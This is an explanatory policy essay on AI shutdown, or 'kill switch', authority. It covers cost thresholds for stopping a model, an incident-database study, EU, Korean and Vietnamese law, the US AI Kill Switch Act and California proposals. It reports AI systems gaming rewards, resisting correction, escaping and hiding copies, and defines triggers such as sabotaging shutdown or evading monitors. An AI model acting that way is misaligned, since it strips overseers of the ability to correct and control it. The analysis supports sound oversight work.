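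In millions of dollars, the developer would lose 10 × 1 = 10 by stopping the model and save, on average, 0.05 × 100 = 5. It therefore has a financial reason to leave the model running. Counting everybody's losses, the stop costs 10 × 3 = 30 and saves 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so someone ought to stop the model. More generally, a stop pays for whoever is deciding if

*p* > *s* ÷ *h*,

where *p* is the chance that the warning is right, *s* is what the stop would cost them and *h* is the harm they would otherwise bear. The developer's threshold is 10%, and the threshold for everyone together is 3%. Between the two, a developer that looks only at its own accounts will keep running a model that it should stop.

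Competition raises the developer's threshold in two ways. Customers who move to a rival during the ten days may never come back, which increases *s*. And if the rival's model can do the same thing, the criminals may switch to it, so the stop prevents less harm. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, objecting that other public models had abilities comparable to those that worried the government in Fable 5. According to Perez, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy describes three situations involving competitors and commits the company to delaying development and deployment as needed in only two of them.

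Customers' dependence on a model tends to grow over time. A hospital that has used a model to sort scans for a month can go back to its old routine. After three years it may no longer employ enough people who know that routine, and its managers will have good reason to ask the developer not to switch the model off. Stopping a system is also more disruptive when it has worked well, and people find a warning about it harder to believe.

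Boeing's 737 MAX shows how doubt and expense can delay a stop even when a public authority clearly has the power to order one. In October 2018 one crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight-control software had repeatedly pushed its nose down. By December the US Federal Aviation Administration had estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The agency grounded the type three days later, after China, the European Union and many others had already done so. Perez cites the grounding as a case of a regulator acting on preliminary evidence. That is a fair description of the three days after the second crash, but the agency could have grounded the type at any point in the previous four and a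 half months.

AI companies sometimes halt or reverse work voluntarily. Perez notes that Anthropic undid part of a model's training in February 2026, after finding that the model was gaming its rewards, and froze some of its training environments in April. It disclosed neither until August. In August, OpenAI also paused any internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security controls, because it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk. Development continued. These decisions are to the companies' credit, but they concerned work in progress, so no customers lost a service they relied on.

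The law can lower a developer's threshold by making the developer pay for more of the harm. If the developer in the example had to cover $500 million of the damage, its threshold would fall to 2% and it would stop the model. California's attorney general is trying something similar with a lawsuit, filed in November, to hold OpenAI responsible for attacks by its agents. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, is more optimistic, arguing that developers able to shut down their agents will win customers that competitors can't. That gives a company a reason to build the ability to shut its agents down, but not necessarily to use it while customers are using the agents.

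### How often people stop harmful systems

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes a legal and institutional problem sound like a problem for engineers, and breaks any stop into four questions:

- What can people stop, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects? (Perez calls these "technical affordances".)
- Who may order or carry out the stop, and over whose objection? ("Interruption authority".)
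- What evidence is enough? ("Epistemic triggers".)
- Whose knowledge counts in deciding? ("Epistemic standing".)

In the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could cut off access, but the company and the government disagreed about the evidence and about who should make the final decision on the models' safety.

To find out what happens in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses kept by a non-profit organisation. The May 2026 edition had 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop a way to classify incidents and applied it to the other 1,400, then set aside 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

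Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez classed the incident as having no stop. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of it producing racist messages, and Perez counted that as a stop. Perez also counted the 737 MAX as stopped, so a stop in this sense can still come very late.

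Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A built-in technical cut-off, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, accounted for only 32.

Perez also judged that all of the other 972 systems could have been stopped, at least in principle. In 340 cases somebody had a usable means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing, though the balance between the two depended heavily on how independently the system acted.

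| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that only produce an output | 467 (87%) | 71 (13%) |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 (58%) | 25 (42%) |
| Agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision | 5 (14%) | 30 (86%) |

The missing element also varied with the type of harm. It was authority in 92% of such cases involving economic harm, 90% of those involving harm to society and 83% of those involving false or damaging information, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm. Perez's examples of missing authority include COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Researchers and defendants documented its errors and racial skew for years, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. The Tesla that drove under a white lorry in 2016 while on Autopilot is an example of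 missing technology, because nothing in the car could recognise the danger in time.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to shutting down AI agents, but it is also the weakest. Of its 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, too few to support a conclusion about them. A car's failure to recognise a lorry is also poor evidence of whether a company can turn off a language model on its own servers. Only two systems in the whole collection resisted a stop: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the Grok chatbot, which kept returning to a political subject after its operators first tried to correct it. The data end before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

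Language models did the first round of classification. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each read every incident without seeing the other's answers, and Perez settled their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some agreement happens by luck. A standard correction for this, Cohen's kappa, gives 0.32 for feasibility on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement, since

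(0.60 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.32.

Agreement between the two models does not guarantee accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five.

The 80% figure is probably too high for AI systems in general, because the database collects things that went wrong and someone who quietly prevents an accident has little reason to report it. Perez also classed harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a remedy that worked across borders. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand would move many of those cases to the technical column. That wouldn't change the finding that people often had a usable stop and didn't use it, but the finding does depend on judgements of feasibility, which often differed between the two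 models.

### What the law already requires

Legislation could supply the authority to order a shutdown where it is missing. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement about stopping in just seven. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The other four mostly deal with a service or its use. In China, for example, regulators can order a provider to suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

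The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that a person can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a halt in a safe state. This category includes certain uses in hiring, lending and education, but probably not the freight company's booking agent. The Act does not define "safe state", and it gives no public authority the power to stop a system this way.

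A business that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use if the business has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. But the business generally can't inspect the model, and depends on the provider for information. It must also tell the provider about a serious incident before it tells the authorities. If another firm substantially modifies a high-risk system, that firm becomes the provider and takes over most of the provider's duties, though the company that trained the model may still be running it. The duty to act can therefore pass to a party that is less able to stop the system.

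The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a popular chatbot, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power concerns a model's availability on the market, so a developer could presumably keep running a withdrawn model in its laboratory.

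South Korea and Vietnam give public officials more direct powers. The head of any central government agency in Korea can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. So many officials have this power that it isn't clear who would use it in an emergency. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies order a suspension themselves. Perez thinks it assigns responsibility more completely than any other national law in the survey. Neither it nor any other law in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply, so there is the least legal preparation for the coarse measures that work without the developer's help.

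The United States has no AI law that lets an official halt a running system. The government used export controls in June. The accord that the president and executives of six technology companies signed in September is voluntary and doesn't cover halting a system. Laws in California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents but don't empower the offices that receive the reports to stop the model. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, and its government has refused to create a kill switch.

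Even a private company defending its own website may be unsure of its rights. When LinkedIn blocked a firm called hiQ, whose software was collecting data from its pages, hiQ obtained a preliminary court order against the block. More than five years passed before a court upheld LinkedIn's contractual restrictions and the two firms agreed to a permanent ban on hiQ's data collection. Perez expects disputes about blocking AI agents to start from cases like this one. A company under attack by an agent would have a much stronger case, but a company that merely found an agent unwelcome might not.

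### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Under the text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to make rules requiring the companies covered to keep the technical ability to:

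- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. The department would update both definitions every year.

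It could issue an emergency order once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Such an incident must happen outside structured testing and can take four forms. An AI system may sabotage or interfere with a lawful instruction to shut it down. It may hide an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. It may act in a way its developer or operator did not intend and cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Or there may be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

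The order must be proportionate, and could require anything from slowing the system to shutting it down. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

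Whether a fine of $20 million a day is enough to deter a company from defying an order depends on how much its model earns. A model that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, far less than the fine. But the fine amounts to $7.3 billion a year, and the largest developers may well earn more than that from a model. Such a company would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. Open defiance still seems unlikely, but because obeying would save the cost of running the model and the government could ask a court to enforce the order, not because of the fine alone.

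The definition of a covered company fits hosted models well and other copies badly.

| Where the model runs | Whom the bill would cover | What an order could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer's commercial service | The developer, above both thresholds | The copies it controls |
| Downloads of an open-weight model whose developer doesn't host it | Probably nobody | Nothing |
| The same open model, sold by a large cloud company | The cloud company, if it earns enough from the model | That company's copies |
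| Its developer's laboratory, before release | Probably nobody | Nothing |
| A hacked server, after an escape | Perhaps the developer, but not the server's owner | The developer's other copies |

A developer that publishes weights without offering a hosted service probably doesn't use a "similar mechanism", since it has nothing to switch off once the weights are downloaded. If it also sells access to the same model, the bill could require it to shut down its own service, but it still couldn't shut down the downloaded copies. When the department updates the definitions, it would have to consider how a model's weights are made available, so it could try to cover developers that only publish weights.

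The bill would handle an escape even less well. A system's unauthorised access to its own weights could sensibly trigger an order, but the order would go to the company offering the model. A cloud company would not be covered merely for unknowingly renting a machine to the escaped copy, nor would the owner of a hacked server. In terms of the coverage condition, the bill compels one member of *W* to act, but not the others who might be able to reach the missing copy.

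The revenue test has a less obvious gap. If "such technology" means a particular model, a model released in June has no revenue from the previous calendar year and can't be covered before January, however much it earns. People know least about new models. The department might instead add together a company's revenue from all its large models, which would close the gap. Congress could easily make that meaning explicit.

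The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both of the summer's incidents, the intrusion at Hugging Face and the Commerce Department having to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Read literally, the bill might not have applied to either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that once agents escape onto the open internet, they are no longer in a test. In the Anthropic case, Amazon's research would probably also count as testing, and Fable 5 was too new to have revenue from the previous year.

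Timing is a further weakness. The emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred, and a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Some triggers, such as sabotaging a shutdown, could come before serious harm, so the government could still use the power before that harm occurs. But if it learns of the sabotage only from the company's report, those 15 days count towards *T*(detect).

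In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended in January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### California's proposals

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in S.B. 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its definition of "full shutdown" included ending a model's training, but covered only those derivatives that the developer controlled. The federal bill has much the same limit in effect, because it covers only companies that offer access. Unlike the federal bill, S.B. 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to carry out a shutdown in some circumstances. Developers would have had to state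 in advance under what conditions they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

A stop can be useful even when it is small. Under the PAUSE Act, another unsuccessful Californian bill, a companion chatbot would have gone silent after a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, and stayed silent until a human moderator had reviewed the messages. Perez counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation.

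Governor Gavin Newsom returned to the subject with an executive order on 18 September 2026. Five days later he named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists an emergency shutoff for leading models among the proposals they were to consider. Their advice went into a state report published on 18 November. The report recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would use this power when a company refused to act itself (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic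 Releases*, 2026).

The report proposes requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut models down. This is a better test than a written assurance. In July, OpenAI could have sincerely stated that it could shut down its research models, yet it took ten days to find the last copy. A drill might have revealed that problem in advance if the inspectors had asked for every checkpoint instead of only watching the main service go offline. A drill would not show what happens when a system hides its copies.

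The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours, and suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies. Companies now choose their own auditors, and a METR staff member told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with their clients. An official who has to decide quickly whether to order a shutdown will rely on what the auditors have found.

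All of these are recommendations so far. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Congress could hinder this. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill in the House, would in its original form stop states from imposing new obligations on developers on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. That list doesn't include shutdown, but a state that can't require audits or reports often won't know there is something to shut down. One of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. She had not published its text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

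### Wrongful and political shutdowns

Anyone who can shut down a dangerous system can also shut down a harmless one. If the warning in the earlier example is false, a ten-day shutdown costs the developer and its customers $30 million and prevents no harm. Some of those customers may be hospitals, where the loss isn't only financial. An official deciding on the shutdown may have the opposite bias from the developer's. The public would blame the official for a disaster but would hardly notice lost business, so the official's threshold for ordering a shutdown might be close to zero.

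Politics could also distort the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act defines a loss-of-control scenario very broadly, to include a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition might cover a shopping assistant that invents a discount to close a sale. Almost every large model does something similar somewhere every day, so a government could find grounds for an order against nearly any company it disliked. The main protection is the requirement that an order be proportionate, but the department that issues the order would also be the first to judge whether it meets that requirement.

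The bill provides for appeals. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department then has five days to answer. If it doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking the department to reconsider does not suspend the order. This is necessary in a real emergency, when a week's delay could defeat the order's purpose, but a company wrongly shut down loses customers while it argues. Perez also points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

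The safeguards that Perez proposes would fill those gaps. An order should identify the activity to be stopped, limit the disruption to other users, give reasons and say what would allow the system to resume. It should also expire after a short time unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. Expiry helps more than it may seem to, because it makes a mistake cheaper without making the first response slower. In the example, suppose that one day is enough to find out whether the warning is true. Pausing the model for that day costs everyone together $3 million, and the other nine days, at $27 million, are needed only if the warning proves right. The pause is then worthwhile if

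1,000*p* > 3 + 27*p*,

or when *p* is above about 0.3%, compared with 3% for an order that lasts ten days regardless. An authority that can order short pauses can reasonably act on much weaker evidence. Repeated renewals could turn a pause into an indefinite shutdown, though, so a court or some other independent body should have to approve them.

Someone could also forge an order. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who sounds official can be hijacked as easily as stopped, and recommends that the parties verify who is issuing a command and whether that person has the authority to issue it. They should do this in a way that the AI system can't influence. Verification takes time, so the parties need to exchange names, keys and telephone numbers before an emergency.

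These procedures won't help much if the people judging the evidence aren't independent. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had drawn closer to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a Commerce Department division whose work includes AI safety. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the division as independent and reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Commerce Department is one of the two bodies that Homeland Security would have to consult before ordering a shutdown. A company that had quarrelled with the president might therefore doubt that the judgement was purely technical, even though the arrangement doesn't show that anyone has altered a finding.

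Political influence could just as easily prevent a justified shutdown. An administration that depends on a company's models, or on its executives' goodwill, might keep judging the evidence too weak. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and only a company that had received an order could use the appeals. A hospital or rival developer that believed a system was dangerous could not use them to challenge the Secretary's decision to leave it running.
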